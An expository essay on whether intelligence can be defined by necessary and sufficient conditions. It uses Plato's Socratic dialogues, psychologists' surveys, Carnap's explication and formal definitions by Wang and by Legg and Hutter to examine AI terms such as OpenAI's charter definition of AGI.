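# Defining Intelligence and the Socratic Method: Do AI Concepts Need Necessary and Sufficient Conditions?

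## What a definition is, and why "intelligence" lacks an agreed one

Intelligence is, roughly, whatever enables a person, an animal or perhaps a machine to learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists have tried to measure it since the early twentieth century, and computer scientists have tried to build it since the 1950s. The word also appears in technical terms such as artificial intelligence (AI), artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks) and superintelligence. Some of these terms determine legal duties, and companies use others to announce milestones, yet the people who use the word "intelligence" have not agreed on a definition. Socrates wanted a definition to fit every case of a thing and nothing else.

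In late September 2026, the science magazine Undark published interviews with five experts on whether AI can ever match human intelligence. In *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?*, a short commentary on the interviews, Downes (2026) reports that most of the five considered machine and human intelligence fundamentally different. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, explained the difference by pointing to the way people attach meaning to words. Downes objects that such an explanation needs an account of how people attach meaning to words, and he suspects that the experts do not have one. He thinks human and machine intelligence are fundamentally the same, with limited differences that come from what each is physically made of.

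At least part of this disagreement is about what the word "intelligence" covers, and none of it, as Downes describes it, depends on a particular thing that a chatbot did or failed to do. Logicians have a few terms for disputes about what a word covers.

### Conditions and counterexamples

The *extension* of a term is the set of things to which it applies. The extension of "triangle" is the set of all triangles. A *necessary condition* is one that everything in the extension must meet. A triangle must have straight sides, but straight sides are not enough to make a figure a triangle, since squares have them too. A *sufficient condition* guarantees that whatever meets it falls under the term. Half of a square cut along the diagonal is always a triangle, although many triangles are not half-squares.

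An *exact definition* is a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. For example, a triangle is a closed plane figure with exactly three sides, all straight. Every triangle meets all of these conditions, and nothing else does. Without "closed", the definition would also include a square with one side missing. Without "straight", it would include a figure made of three arcs, and without "exactly three", it would include a square.

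Someone might define "game" as a contest under rules which the players try to win. But patience is a game with no opponent, and children who play a game by dancing in a ring to a rhyme are not trying to win anything. Each of these is a *counterexample*, a single case that shows a definition is wrong, here because it is too narrow. A lawsuit is a counterexample that shows the definition is also too broad, since both parties try to win a contest under rules but are not playing a game. Revising the definition tends to invite new counterexamples. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who made "game" a famous example, denied that any one feature is common to all games. People can still easily tell games like chess from other activities like dentistry without being able to define "game".

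"Intelligence" seems hard to define exactly, like "game" and unlike "triangle". *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes the AI researcher Roger Schank, who wrote that intelligence means getting better over time. Taken literally, that definition includes cheeses that improve with age. Schank presumably meant that performance improves with experience, which excludes cheese. But it also excludes a program that stopped changing when its training ended, however many theorems it can prove. Whether this shows that the definition is wrong or that the program isn't intelligent depends on what sort of definition Schank was giving.

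### Four things that people call a definition

The psychologist Quinn McNemar (1964) reported that a British colleague had found twelve definitions of the word "definition". Four are enough to classify most of what people say about intelligence, and Legg and Hutter's collection includes an example of each.

Lexicographers report how people use words. The American Heritage Dictionary defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge", and that entry is correct if English speakers use the word that way. If they began calling thermostats intelligent, the entry would need revision, even though thermostats themselves would not have changed.

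In a *stipulation*, a speaker says how they will use a word. The psychologist W. V. Bingham wrote in 1937 that "we shall use the term 'intelligence' to mean" an organism's ability to solve new problems. Nobody can refute this, because Bingham was not claiming that anyone else used the word that way. A critic can only object that the stipulation is useless for his purpose or that he drifts back to the ordinary sense. More recently, Hector Zenil of King's College London, interviewed for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), took "superintelligence" to mean a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever can be predicted. By that definition, no human is superintelligent. Zenil built a test based on it and gave the test to leading chatbots, but the results bear only on superintelligence in his sense. He also said that there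 are no clear boundaries between AGI and superintelligence.

Some definitions are *accounts of what the thing really is*, as when chemists found that water is H₂O. The psychologist J. Peterson held that intelligence is a biological mechanism that combines the effects of many stimuli into a more or less unified effect on behaviour. A claim like this can be false even if every English speaker uses the word correctly, and only research into minds and brains could show it to be true. This is the most ambitious kind of definition, and Downes found it missing from the Undark interviews.

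Finally, a definition can give a *procedure for measuring*. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, the imitation game, is also of this kind. A computer passes if an interrogator cannot tell its answers from a person's. *Not cheating on the Turing Test* (Alberts, 2020) describes this as an operational definition, under which the machine has to behave in a sufficiently human-like way but need not reproduce what goes on inside a human head.

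Boring's procedural definition has the merit of always yielding an answer, but critics have been hard on it. Sternberg and Kaufman, in *Human Abilities*, call it empty and circular. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, call it "semifacetious" and add that some psychologists went on using the tests as if it were true, mainly because they had little else. The charge of circularity is only half right, because anyone can break the circle by listing the tests by name. But the list gives no reason for including one test and leaving out another, and changing the list changes the extension of "intelligence". Lewis Terman (1921), himself a maker of intelligence scales, had already warned in his contribution to *Intelligence and Its Measurement* against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests of a given scale.

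Suppose four people, each holding one of these definitions, are asked whether a large language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, is intelligent. The reader of the American Heritage Dictionary says yes, because the model acquires knowledge in training and applies it in its answers. Bingham's follower says no, because it is not an organism. Peterson's follower also says no, but because intelligence is a biological mechanism and the program has no biology. Boring's follower asks for its score on an intelligence test. The first two do not contradict each other, since one is reporting how the word is used in English and the other is applying a private rule for using it. Peterson's follower is making a claim about nature and needs evidence for it, particularly for the word "biological", which rules out every machine before anyone has examined one.

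Real exchanges are messier because speakers seldom say which kind of definition they are giving. In 2026 the AI researcher Yann LeCun declared that current language models are not intelligent. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, his reason was that people show real intelligence when they solve new problems without prior training, and that accumulated knowledge and learned skills do not count. That could be a stipulation or a theory of what intelligence is. It would be a poor report of how people have used the word, because the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon explicitly included "knowledge possessed" in his 1921 definition of intelligence.

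### A century of asking the experts

Psychologists noticed early that they had no common definition of intelligence, and more than once they tried to find one by asking experts. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* ran a symposium called *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, which presented the views of fourteen leading investigators by Urbina and Dillon's count. Most of them equated intelligence with one or more specific abilities. Terman chose abstract thinking. Others chose the ability to learn or to adapt to the environment, which Sternberg and Kaufman identify as the symposium's two main emphases. The contributors also disagreed about how broad the concept was. Some limited it to knowledge and cognition, while others included qualities such as perseverance, which most people would attribute to character.

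In the symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Edward Thorndike of Teachers College, Columbia, wrote that psychologists would agree in "say, ninety per cent of the cases" if they sorted human behaviour by whether intellect, character, skill or temperament was mainly at work. If they tried to make the division absolute, they might agree very seldom. Hoeing corn is easy to tell from studying botany, but many kinds of behaviour fall between the two, and a great scholar's achievement may owe something to the eye muscles that make reading a pleasure. Thorndike thought it probably unwise to spend much time on sharp boundaries. He called definitions pragmatic and offered a working definition of intellect as the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact. The ninety per cent figure is his guess, but he expected psychologists to agree about most cases and very little about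 a definition. These two kinds of agreement are easily confused, which makes his remark the most useful in the symposium.

Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with twenty-four experts, whose essays appeared in the book *What Is Intelligence?* (Sternberg, 1986). Lloyd Humphreys called his essay "Describing the Elephant". Earl Hunt called his "The Heffalump of Intelligence", after the animal that Winnie-the-Pooh tries to trap without knowing what it looks like. Arthur Jensen put the word "definition" in quotation marks in his title. Urbina and Dillon report that the editors needed fifty-five categories and combinations of categories to classify the twenty-four definitions. Some contributors started from biology, others from cognition or from motivation and goals. Anne Anastasi placed intelligence in behaviour rather than in the individual.

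Urbina and Dillon conclude that the definitions had become more sophisticated by 1986 and that the experts' views may have grown further apart. Their caution on the second point is justified. The later survey had ten more contributors, from a field that had expanded a good deal in sixty-five years, and a larger, more mixed group will give more varied answers even if no school of thought has changed. The two surveys show only that two generations of specialists, asked directly, did not converge on a definition.

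Legg and Hutter, both AI researchers, are more hopeful. Their collection has 71 numbered definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They reject the view that intelligence can be described only approximately. They argue that many of the definitions differ only in wording, and they identify three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it has to do with success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combine these features into their own definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and have also turned it into a mathematical formula.

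The collection supports this only partly, because the overlap between definitions is uneven. The word "goal" occurs in nine of the eighteen definitions by AI researchers, in two of the thirty-five by psychologists (a few more speak of ends or purposes) and in none of the eighteen from dictionaries and other collective sources. "Learn" or "learning" occurs in twelve of the eighteen collective definitions but in only two of those by AI researchers. Legg and Hutter reply that learning is implicit in their definition, because an agent that could not learn would not succeed in a wide range of environments. That is plausible, but it makes learning a means to something else, whereas many dictionaries treat it as the core of the concept.

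Some entries cannot be merged. Cyril Burt wanted to rule out the effects of a child's zeal and industry when measuring intelligence, while the psychologist George Stoddard required the intelligent person to keep up difficult activities under conditions that demand concentrated energy and resistance to emotion. The collection also mixes dictionary entries with stipulations, theories and Boring's measuring procedure, so writers whose entries share a feature may not have defended it on the same grounds. Legg and Hutter partly concede the point when they write that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct. They recommend definitions that are concise, precise and general, which are virtues of a good stipulation.

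Timothy Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, looks back at the same collection and thinks it is perhaps unrealistic to expect more effort and synthesis to produce a universal definition. He instead lists commonly acknowledged features, including learning, planning, abstraction and efficiency, each a matter of degree. He also notes that the field began without a definition. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in the proposal for a 1956 workshop. The proposal was written to secure funds and did not define the term. Nguyen sees the lack of a definition as a problem because a concept determines what counts as evidence and progress, and researchers without a shared concept each judge progress by the standards of their own programme.

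McNemar observed that tests of general intelligence built on different definitions correlate with one another about as highly as their reliability allows, and he inferred that they measure the same thing. This is a strong argument when applied to humans. If a test of abstract reasoning and a test of learning rank people in nearly the same order, it matters little which one we call a test of intelligence. Thorndike had stressed that scores on single tasks never correlate perfectly, but a test that samples many tasks can average out much of the difference between them.

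The argument does not carry over to machines, however. McNemar's correlations hold for people, whose abilities tend to go together. Nguyen notes that AI systems can be superhuman at some tasks and fail at very basic ones. Whether such a system counts as intelligent may depend on whether the definition is "solves hard problems" or "adapts to any environment". So the loose definition that psychologists could work with for a century creates a practical difficulty for anyone who has to classify AI systems.

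That leaves two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. Can anyone define intelligence exactly, with conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient? And does anyone need such a definition to classify AI systems well?

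## How the Socratic method tests a definition

The demand for exact definitions goes back to a group of short dialogues that Plato wrote in the fourth century BCE. In each, Plato's character Socrates asks someone who seems to know about a virtue what that virtue is. The conversations usually end without an answer.

Socrates tests a proposed definition by showing that it conflicts with other things the speaker accepts, a method scholars call the *elenchus*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, the speaker must answer every question according to his own beliefs, and he, rather than any audience, judges the outcome. Socrates gets him to agree to further statements until these contradict the definition. The speaker must then give up either the definition or one of the other statements. Either choice is logically open to him, but he usually drops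 the definition because he is surer of the rest.

### Euthyphro on piety

In the *Euthyphro*, the title character is about to prosecute his father for murder over the death of a hired labourer. His relatives think it impious for a son to do this, but Euthyphro says they are wrong about how the gods see the matter. Socrates asks whether Euthyphro understands piety well enough to have no fear of acting impiously himself. Euthyphro insists that he does, so Socrates asks him what piety is.

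Euthyphro answers that piety is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer even if the wrongdoer is his father. Socrates does not deny that the prosecution is pious, but he gets Euthyphro to agree that many other actions are too, and reminds him that the question was about the one feature that makes all of them pious. Socrates wants to use that feature as a standard for judging any action. Green (2023), in *The “Socratic Fallacy” and the Priority of Controversy*, compares Euthyphro to someone who is asked what makes a shape a quadrilateral and replies that this square is one.

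Euthyphro then offers a general formula, that the pious is what the gods love and the impious is what they hate. This is the sort of answer Socrates asked for, and he can now test it. Euthyphro believes that the gods quarrel. Socrates points out that people do not become enemies over numbers, sizes or weights, because they can calculate, measure or weigh. They become enemies over right and wrong, and presumably the gods do too. The refutation has four steps:

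1. An action is pious if gods love it and impious if gods hate it.
2. The gods disagree about right and wrong, so some of them love actions that others hate.
3. Therefore some actions are both pious and impious.
4. But no action is both, since the pious and the impious are opposites.

Step 1 is the definition, and Euthyphro accepts steps 2 and 4 on other grounds. Someone who believed in a single god, or in gods who never quarrelled, would reject step 2 and could keep the definition. So the argument refutes Euthyphro, but not everyone who might offer the same definition. Scholars disagree about how much the elenchus can achieve if its premises rest only on the partner's agreement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Hugh Benson thinks it may only expose confusion, while Gregory Vlastos argued that Socrates has grounds for keeping beliefs that have survived many tests.

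With Socrates' help, Euthyphro revises his definition so that the pious is what *all* the gods love. This removes the contradiction but excludes every action the gods disagree about, which may well include prosecuting one's father.

Socrates raises a different objection by asking whether the gods love pious actions because the actions are pious, or whether the actions are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro chooses the first option. The rest of Socrates' argument is notoriously hard to follow, and Cohen, in *Socrates on the Definition of Piety*, reconstructs it by distinguishing two senses of "because". A parcel is a carried thing because someone carries it, but nobody's reason for carrying it is that it is a carried thing. Similarly, an action is god-loved because the gods love it, but its being god-loved cannot be their reason for loving it. Euthyphro has said that their reason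 for loving pious actions is that they are pious, so being pious and being god-loved are not the same. If the gods have a reason for their approval, it must lie in some other feature of the actions, and that feature belongs in the definition.

This argument would work even if the gods loved every pious action and nothing else. Socrates wants a definition not only to fit every case and exclude everything else, but also to explain what makes something a case. For example, having three straight sides makes a plane figure a triangle. If geometers happened to delight in all triangles and no other figures, "figure that delights geometers" would apply to exactly the right figures but would not explain what makes them triangles. Benjamin Jowett, the Victorian translator whose summary accompanies Project Gutenberg's *Euthyphro*, says that Euthyphro has given an attribute of piety and not its essence.

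A test that separated intelligent systems from all others without error could fail in the same way. It would be enough for someone who only needed to sort systems, but a psychologist would not learn from it what intelligence is.

Euthyphro never finds a definition that withstands Socrates' questions. He and Socrates try to define piety as a part of justice, but they cannot say which part and return to defining it as what the gods love.

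### Too narrow and too broad

The *Laches* has clearer examples of a definition that covers too little and one that covers too much. Laches, a general, defines courage as staying at one's post and not running away. This is too narrow, and Laches already knew of at least one counterexample, because he had just praised Socrates for his conduct during the Athenian retreat at Delium. Socrates adds other cases, including the Scythian horsemen, who fought while fleeing, and people who are brave at sea, in illness or in poverty.

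Laches then tries defining courage as endurance of the soul. But he believes that courage is always a fine thing, and foolish endurance is not. Restricting courage to wise endurance doesn't help either, because a diver without training seems braver than an expert who makes the same dive.

In Plato's *Laches*, the general Nicias proposes that courage is knowledge of what should inspire fear or confidence. Socrates takes this to mean knowledge of future goods and evils. He argues that nobody can have such knowledge about the future alone, so it must cover all good and evil, which would make it the whole of virtue. But Nicias had agreed that courage is only a part of virtue, so his definition is too broad. Socrates shows this from Nicias's own beliefs about how the virtues are related, without using an example of a particular act.

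### OpenAI's definition of AGI

The same method works on a definition from the AI industry. OpenAI published a charter in April 2018, as The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the company's aims in *Our principles* in April 2026. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the new document is less about AGI and more about power. But the charter's definition of AGI is still one of the best known.

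OpenAI introduced the formula with the words "by which we mean", so it is a stipulation that other people's use of "AGI" cannot refute. But the elenchus only requires another claim that the speaker accepts. OpenAI chose a name containing the words "general intelligence", and its *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". If a system could fit that description without meeting the charter's formula, or the reverse, the two would conflict.

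Suppose engineers write a separate program for each of several thousand kinds of paid work, and add a switchboard that sends each job to the right program. Each program works without supervision and does its job better than people do, and together the programs cover most paid work. None of them can do or learn anything else, so if a new trade appears, the system will be useless at it until the engineers write another program. This system meets OpenAI's definition. Someone could insist that it is generally intelligent because it covers so many jobs, but they would have to accept that a general intelligence may be unable to learn.

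Suppose AGI is defined as machines that outperform people at most valuable work, and imagine a country where most of that work is farm labour. Driverless ploughs and harvesters that outperform the farmhands count as AGI there. If the owner ships them to a country where most of the valuable work is done by lawyers and nurses, they no longer count as AGI, although the machines haven't changed.

Some general intelligences also fail to meet the formula. An exact digital copy of an ordinary person's mind, running at human speed, could learn a trade, follow an argument or plan a holiday, so if people have general intelligence, the copy does too. But it would only match that one person, and most jobs have workers who do them better. A system that surpassed every mathematician and every lawyer might also fail if it had no body and more than half of all valuable work required one. A system of any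 ability might fail if its operators had to approve its every step, because it would not be highly autonomous.

OpenAI could repair its formula against each of these cases, but every repair has a price.

| Repair | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "outperform" with "match" | The copied mind can count | Someone has to choose whom a system must match, typical workers or the best ones |
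| Replace "economically valuable work" with "cognitive work" | The system without a body counts and the farm machines do not | Surgery and nursing mix thought with manual skill, and the definition no longer tracks effects on the economy |
| Require the ability to learn new kinds of work | The bundle no longer counts | A system that could replace most workers is not AGI |
| Fix the list of jobs at a certain date | Shipping a machine abroad does not change its status | The list goes out of date as work changes |
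| Drop "highly autonomous" | The closely supervised system can count | So can tools that do well only because skilled people steer them |

These drawbacks matter because OpenAI attached a promise to the term. Its charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Suppose such a project is about to finish the bundle of programs. The promise applies under the original formula, but it would not if OpenAI added the requirement to learn, even though the bundle could put most people out of work. Adding the requirement therefore makes the formula a better account of general intelligence but a worse trigger for a promise about a technology that could upend the economy. The counterexamples are much weaker objections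 to the formula as a rule for when OpenAI should step aside than as an account of what general intelligence is.

OpenAI and Microsoft tried a different solution in their commercial agreement, part of which depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Willison (2026) quotes a version under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In February 2026 the companies described the contractual definition and the process as unchanged, two months before they announced the next phase of their partnership. A panel can give a verdict on the bundle or the copied mind where a formula goes wrong. But Socrates' question to Euthyphro also applies to the panel: do the experts verify that a system is AGI because it is, or is it AGI because they have verified it? The second answer works in a contract, since the parties can agree to accept whatever the panel decides. But the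 experts cannot use their own verdict as a reason for reaching it, so they still need the kind of criterion Socrates was asking for.

### Does the definition have to come first?

In several places Socrates seems to claim that people who cannot define a thing cannot know much else about it. In the *Hippias Major*, after he praises some parts of a speech as fine and criticises others as ugly, an imaginary questioner asks how he can know which are which if he cannot say what the fine is. In the *Meno* he says that he does not know at all what virtue is, and so cannot know whether it is teachable. He adds that someone who had no idea who Meno was could not know whether Meno was rich or good-looking.

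These remarks rest on the *priority of definition*, the principle that one cannot know whether something is an F, or what Fs are like, before knowing what F is. If the principle holds for intelligence, nobody can yet know whether any machine or person is intelligent.

In 1966 the British philosopher Peter Geach attacked this way of thinking in a commentary on the *Euthyphro*, and called it the "Socratic fallacy". Wolfsdorf, in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes the two propositions that Geach attributed to Socrates. In slightly simplified form, they are:

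- (A) If you know that you are applying a term "T" correctly, you must be able to give a general criterion for being T.
- (B) It is no use trying to arrive at the meaning of "T" by giving examples of things that are T.

Together, (A) and (B) leave an inquirer with no way to begin. According to (A), someone who is trying to find out what courage is and has no criterion yet does not know that any act is courageous. According to (B), collecting acts that seem courageous will not produce a criterion either. Green illustrates this with people blind from birth who try to work out what redness is. Others have told them that apples and fire extinguishers are red, but they cannot check the examples.

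Geach thought (A) was false. People know "heaps of things", he wrote, without being able to define the words they use to state them, and a set of examples may sometimes be more useful than a formal definition. He described a philosopher who would not accept that a proper name is a word in a sentence until someone rigorously defined "word". Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, traces Geach's view to Wittgenstein, who rejected Socrates' demand for a common feature altogether. Geach did not claim that people could always do without definitions. If they broadly agree on the examples, they can look for a criterion that fits them, and if they agree on a criterion, they can use it to check the examples. He thought discussion was futile if they agree on neither, because they cannot tell whether they mean the same thing by the word.

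Meno had already raised a similar problem with Socrates, asking how anyone can look for something without knowing at all what it is. It seems that people who know what they are looking for have no need to search, and that people who don't will not recognise it when they find it. Plato's reply, that learning is the soul's recollection of what it once knew, has few defenders today. A simpler reply is that inquirers usually have partial knowledge. Someone who can pick out most samples of water without knowing what water is made of knows enough to start looking and still has its composition to discover.

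### Replies to Geach

One defence is that Socrates did not hold the principle in Plato's earliest dialogues. According to Wolfsdorf, Vlastos and John Beversluis conceded that Socrates is committed to it in the *Hippias Major* and the *Meno*, but they assigned these dialogues to a later, transitional stage. One explanation for the change is that Plato had become more interested in mathematics, where definitions come first. On their reading, Socrates expects a definition in the *Euthyphro* and the *Laches* only from experts who claim they can decide difficult cases. He also seems to claim some ethical knowledge of his own without having definitions, which is hard to reconcile with the principle.

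Wolfsdorf rejects the division into stages, which Vlastos had based on a change of method, from refuting other people's definitions to a less adversarial kind of inquiry. But Socrates contributes ideas of his own in the *Laches* and the *Euthyphro*, and Meno and Hippias each propose the first three definitions for him to examine in the supposedly later dialogues. Wolfsdorf also examined thirty-two passages in which scholars had found Socrates claiming ethical knowledge, and he accepts only five as genuine, none from a dialogue about a definition. He concludes that Socrates did hold the principle in those dialogues, though only about virtue and related matters.

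His case against the division is strong. His own conclusion is less secure, because he explains the five genuine claims as serving Plato's dramatic purposes, and almost any inconvenient line in a dialogue could be explained that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious, saying that no text unequivocally commits Socrates to the principle.

Prior thinks that Plato did accept it, and that it does no harm. The Greek word *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge", meant for Plato something that its possessor could explain. In this demanding sense, nobody knows that an act is courageous until they can say what makes acts courageous. Examples can still help people find a definition. In a passage that Wolfsdorf quotes, Prior compares the search for a definition to any other attempt at classification. People start with a list of alleged examples, look for a criterion, and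 then use it to remove the examples that don't belong. They only need reasonable confidence that some of the examples are genuine. Naturalists who listed whales among the fish could still learn from the rest of the list what fish have in common, and then remove the whales.

This is a good answer to (B), and it shows that (B) does not follow from (A), though Geach thought it did. It is a weaker defence of (A) than it seems. When Geach said that we know heaps of things, he meant "know" in the everyday sense, and Prior does not deny that we know things in that sense. They disagree mainly about what Plato meant by "know".

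Wolfsdorf agrees that Socrates can search without knowledge, but he doubts that the comparison with classification fits what Socrates does. A scientist's list must consist mostly of genuine examples, or the criterion will be wrong. Socrates hardly ever makes such a list. Wolfsdorf counts twenty-five proposed definitions in six dialogues, and Socrates collects several examples and asks what they have in common only once, in the *Laches*. Elsewhere he mostly uses examples to refute definitions. His arguments rest on general assumptions, such as that courage is always fine, which he seldom defends and his partners almost always grant. Wolfsdorf finds no compelling reason in the dialogues to believe that these assumptions are true. The test of OpenAI's definition has the same weakness. The bundle of programs is a counterexample only for people who already believe that a general intelligence must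 be able to learn new kinds of work, and the test does not prove that belief.

### Definitions for disputed cases

Other scholars think that Socrates asked for definitions only where people disagreed. Alexander Nehamas reads Socrates in the *Euthyphro* as claiming that a man who is sure of something as controversial as prosecuting his father ought to have an account that justifies his confidence. This is much weaker than claiming that nobody can recognise a pious act without a definition. Green generalises Nehamas's reading into what he calls the Principle of Controversy. When people dispute whether something is an F, or whether Fs have a certain property, they should settle the dispute by giving an account of what F is. This is a rule about how to conduct an inquiry, and it places no limit on what people can know.

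The *Laches* supports Green. Socrates calls both horsemen and foot soldiers warriors without defining "warrior". He asks what speed is and has an answer within a few lines, whereas the question about courage takes up the rest of the dialogue. His remark to Euthyphro about measuring and weighing also supports Green, since it separates disagreements that people know how to settle from those that make them enemies.

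The *Hippias Major* is harder to reconcile with Green's principle. Wolfsdorf points out that nothing suggests the speeches Socrates had been judging were unusual, so the questioner seems to challenge everyday judgments as well as difficult ones. Green replies that the questioner is attacking Socrates' credentials as a critic. Wolfsdorf also notes that Socrates overturns beliefs that hardly anyone had disputed. Most Greeks would have thought it just to harm an enemy, but in the first book of the *Republic* Socrates argues that it is never just to harm anyone. This is a problem for the view that easy cases are permanently safe from challenge, but it does not refute Green's principle, because a belief becomes controversial once somebody makes a serious argument against it.

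Whatever Socrates believed, (B) is false, because examples can guide an inquiry before it has a definition, provided that most of them are sound. (A) is false of everyday knowledge. It is still reasonable to ask for an account in disputed cases, and Geach did not object to this, because he also thought that people who share neither examples nor a criterion will make no progress.

This demand for a definition matters in AI because the arguments are about systems that do some things better than any human and fail at others that a child finds easy. People can tell without a definition that a healthy adult has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not, but these examples don't settle the arguments, because the question is which of the two such a system resembles in the ways that matter. People can settle a dispute about weight by using a scale, but they have no agreed procedure for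 settling this one.

Even here, the parties may need much less than an exact definition. They can agree that a system is not AGI if they share one necessary condition that it fails, or that it is AGI if they share one sufficient condition that it meets. For example, if both accept that AGI must be able to learn new kinds of work, they can rule out the bundle of programs even if they disagree about everything else. But they often disagree about the condition itself. One person thinks a general intelligence has to learn, another thinks it only has to do the work, and each uses the bundle as evidence against the other's definition.

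## Exact definitions of intelligence

Two people who disagree about whether a general intelligence must be able to learn could agree on a more exact concept to use in place of the ordinary one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this *explication* and explained it most fully in a 1950 book on probability. The best case for defining intelligence exactly is based on explication, because the new definition does not have to match everything people already mean by the word.

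### Carnap's explication

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes it, an explication begins with examples and informal remarks that pick out one use of a word. When the logician Alfred Tarski explicated "true", for instance, he dealt with true sentences and left true friends aside. The philosopher then replaces the vague concept with a more exact one. Carnap listed four requirements for the replacement, each a matter of degree:

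- *Similarity*: it should serve the purpose for which people used the old concept, though it may apply to different things.
- *Exactness*: it should have clear rules of use.
- *Fruitfulness*: it should be useful in theories, for example in stating general laws.
- *Simplicity*: if several candidates do equally well on the other three requirements, the simplest is best.

Carnap's example was the word "fish", which people once applied to whales. In his account, the old word did cover whales, and zoologists replaced the old concept with one that excludes them because it was more useful for biology. Prior instead describes naturalists who remove whales from their list of fish as correcting a mistake.

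Counterexamples are much less damaging to an explication than to a Socratic definition. Euthyphro had to give up his definition once it clashed with his other beliefs about piety, but a zoologist can admit that sailors call whales fish and still keep a concept of fish that excludes them. To defeat an explication, a critic has to show that it does its job badly or that another concept would do it better.

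Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept does not solve the typical philosophical problem but only serves "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that a problem that disappears when someone states it precisely was never a real problem. He also denied that ordinary language has any special authority, because exact languages grew out of it gradually and people could have grown up speaking a very different language.

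Both can be right, depending on who is asking. Suppose an old law protects "fish" and its drafters meant to include whales. The zoologists' concept is better for biology, but a judge who uses it will misread the law. An engineer comparing two ways of training a program may need only a number that predicts which program will cope better with new tasks. Someone who wonders whether a chatbot understands her has a different question, and she can use the engineer's number to answer it only if there is some reason to think that it tracks understanding.

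### Wang's working definition

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang applies Carnap's four requirements to intelligence. He argues that a definition similar enough to the ordinary concept must count an average human as intelligent and leave room for intelligent animals, machines and aliens. It should also exclude an ordinary program that sorts a list. An exact definition must not rely on words like "mind" or "consciousness", which are just as hard to define.

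Wang gives fruitfulness the most weight. He distinguishes a dictionary definition from a *working definition*, which sets a goal for research. He argues that anyone who claims to be building AI already has a working definition, even if it shows only in their choice of methods and tests. Someone who thinks intelligence lies in the structure of the brain will try to model the brain, and may count an accurate model as a success even if it solves no practical problem. Someone who thinks intelligence is the ability to solve hard problems will be satisfied with a program that solves them by any method, even one that works nothing like a mind. Wang thinks these projects have different goals, because they require incompatible design decisions.

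His own working definition is that intelligence is an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The insufficiency involves three conditions. The system is finite, so it can only process and remember so much. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, with no restrictions on what it may be told or asked to do. To adapt, the system must use its past experience to deal with the future, but it need not succeed, since the future may be unlike the past.

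By this definition, a program that sorts lists has no intelligence, because it already has a complete procedure for its one task and enough time to carry it out. Wang says the opposite of intelligence is a constant ability, however impressive, rather than an inability to solve problems. His definition therefore excludes the bundle of job programs from the OpenAI charter test, because none of them can take on a new kind of work.

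Wang's definition suits researchers who want to build systems that cope with the unexpected, and Wang has designed a reasoning program around it. But the definition is less exact than it looks. Any real system has some knowledge and lacks some, and the definition gives no method for deciding how much adaptation is enough or for comparing two systems that both adapt. Wang accepts that intelligence comes in degrees and that a definition should help to determine them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, unlike Wang's, assigns every system a number.

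### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this definition into a formula in four steps.

They start with an *agent*, written π, and an *environment*, written μ. On each turn, the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent can be anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, including a person pressing buttons. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps track of the results can learn to make a better guess. The reward stands in for a goal, much as a trainer uses treats to show a dog what to do.

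Next, Legg and Hutter measure how well the agent does in a single environment. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. They consider only environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter then define the set E, which contains every environment of this kind that a computer program could describe. Because E is infinite, the environments cannot all count equally, so they give simpler ones more weight. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. For example, a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while most random strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. An environment's weight is 2 to the power of minus K(μ), so each additional bit of complexity halves the weight.

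Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. A more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. 10 is the correct answer on an intelligence test, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same habit of thought.

Finally, they multiply the agent's expected reward in each environment by the environment's weight and add up the results:

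Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ (upsilon) stands for the agent's universal intelligence, a single number that does not depend on how the agent works inside or on how other agents perform.
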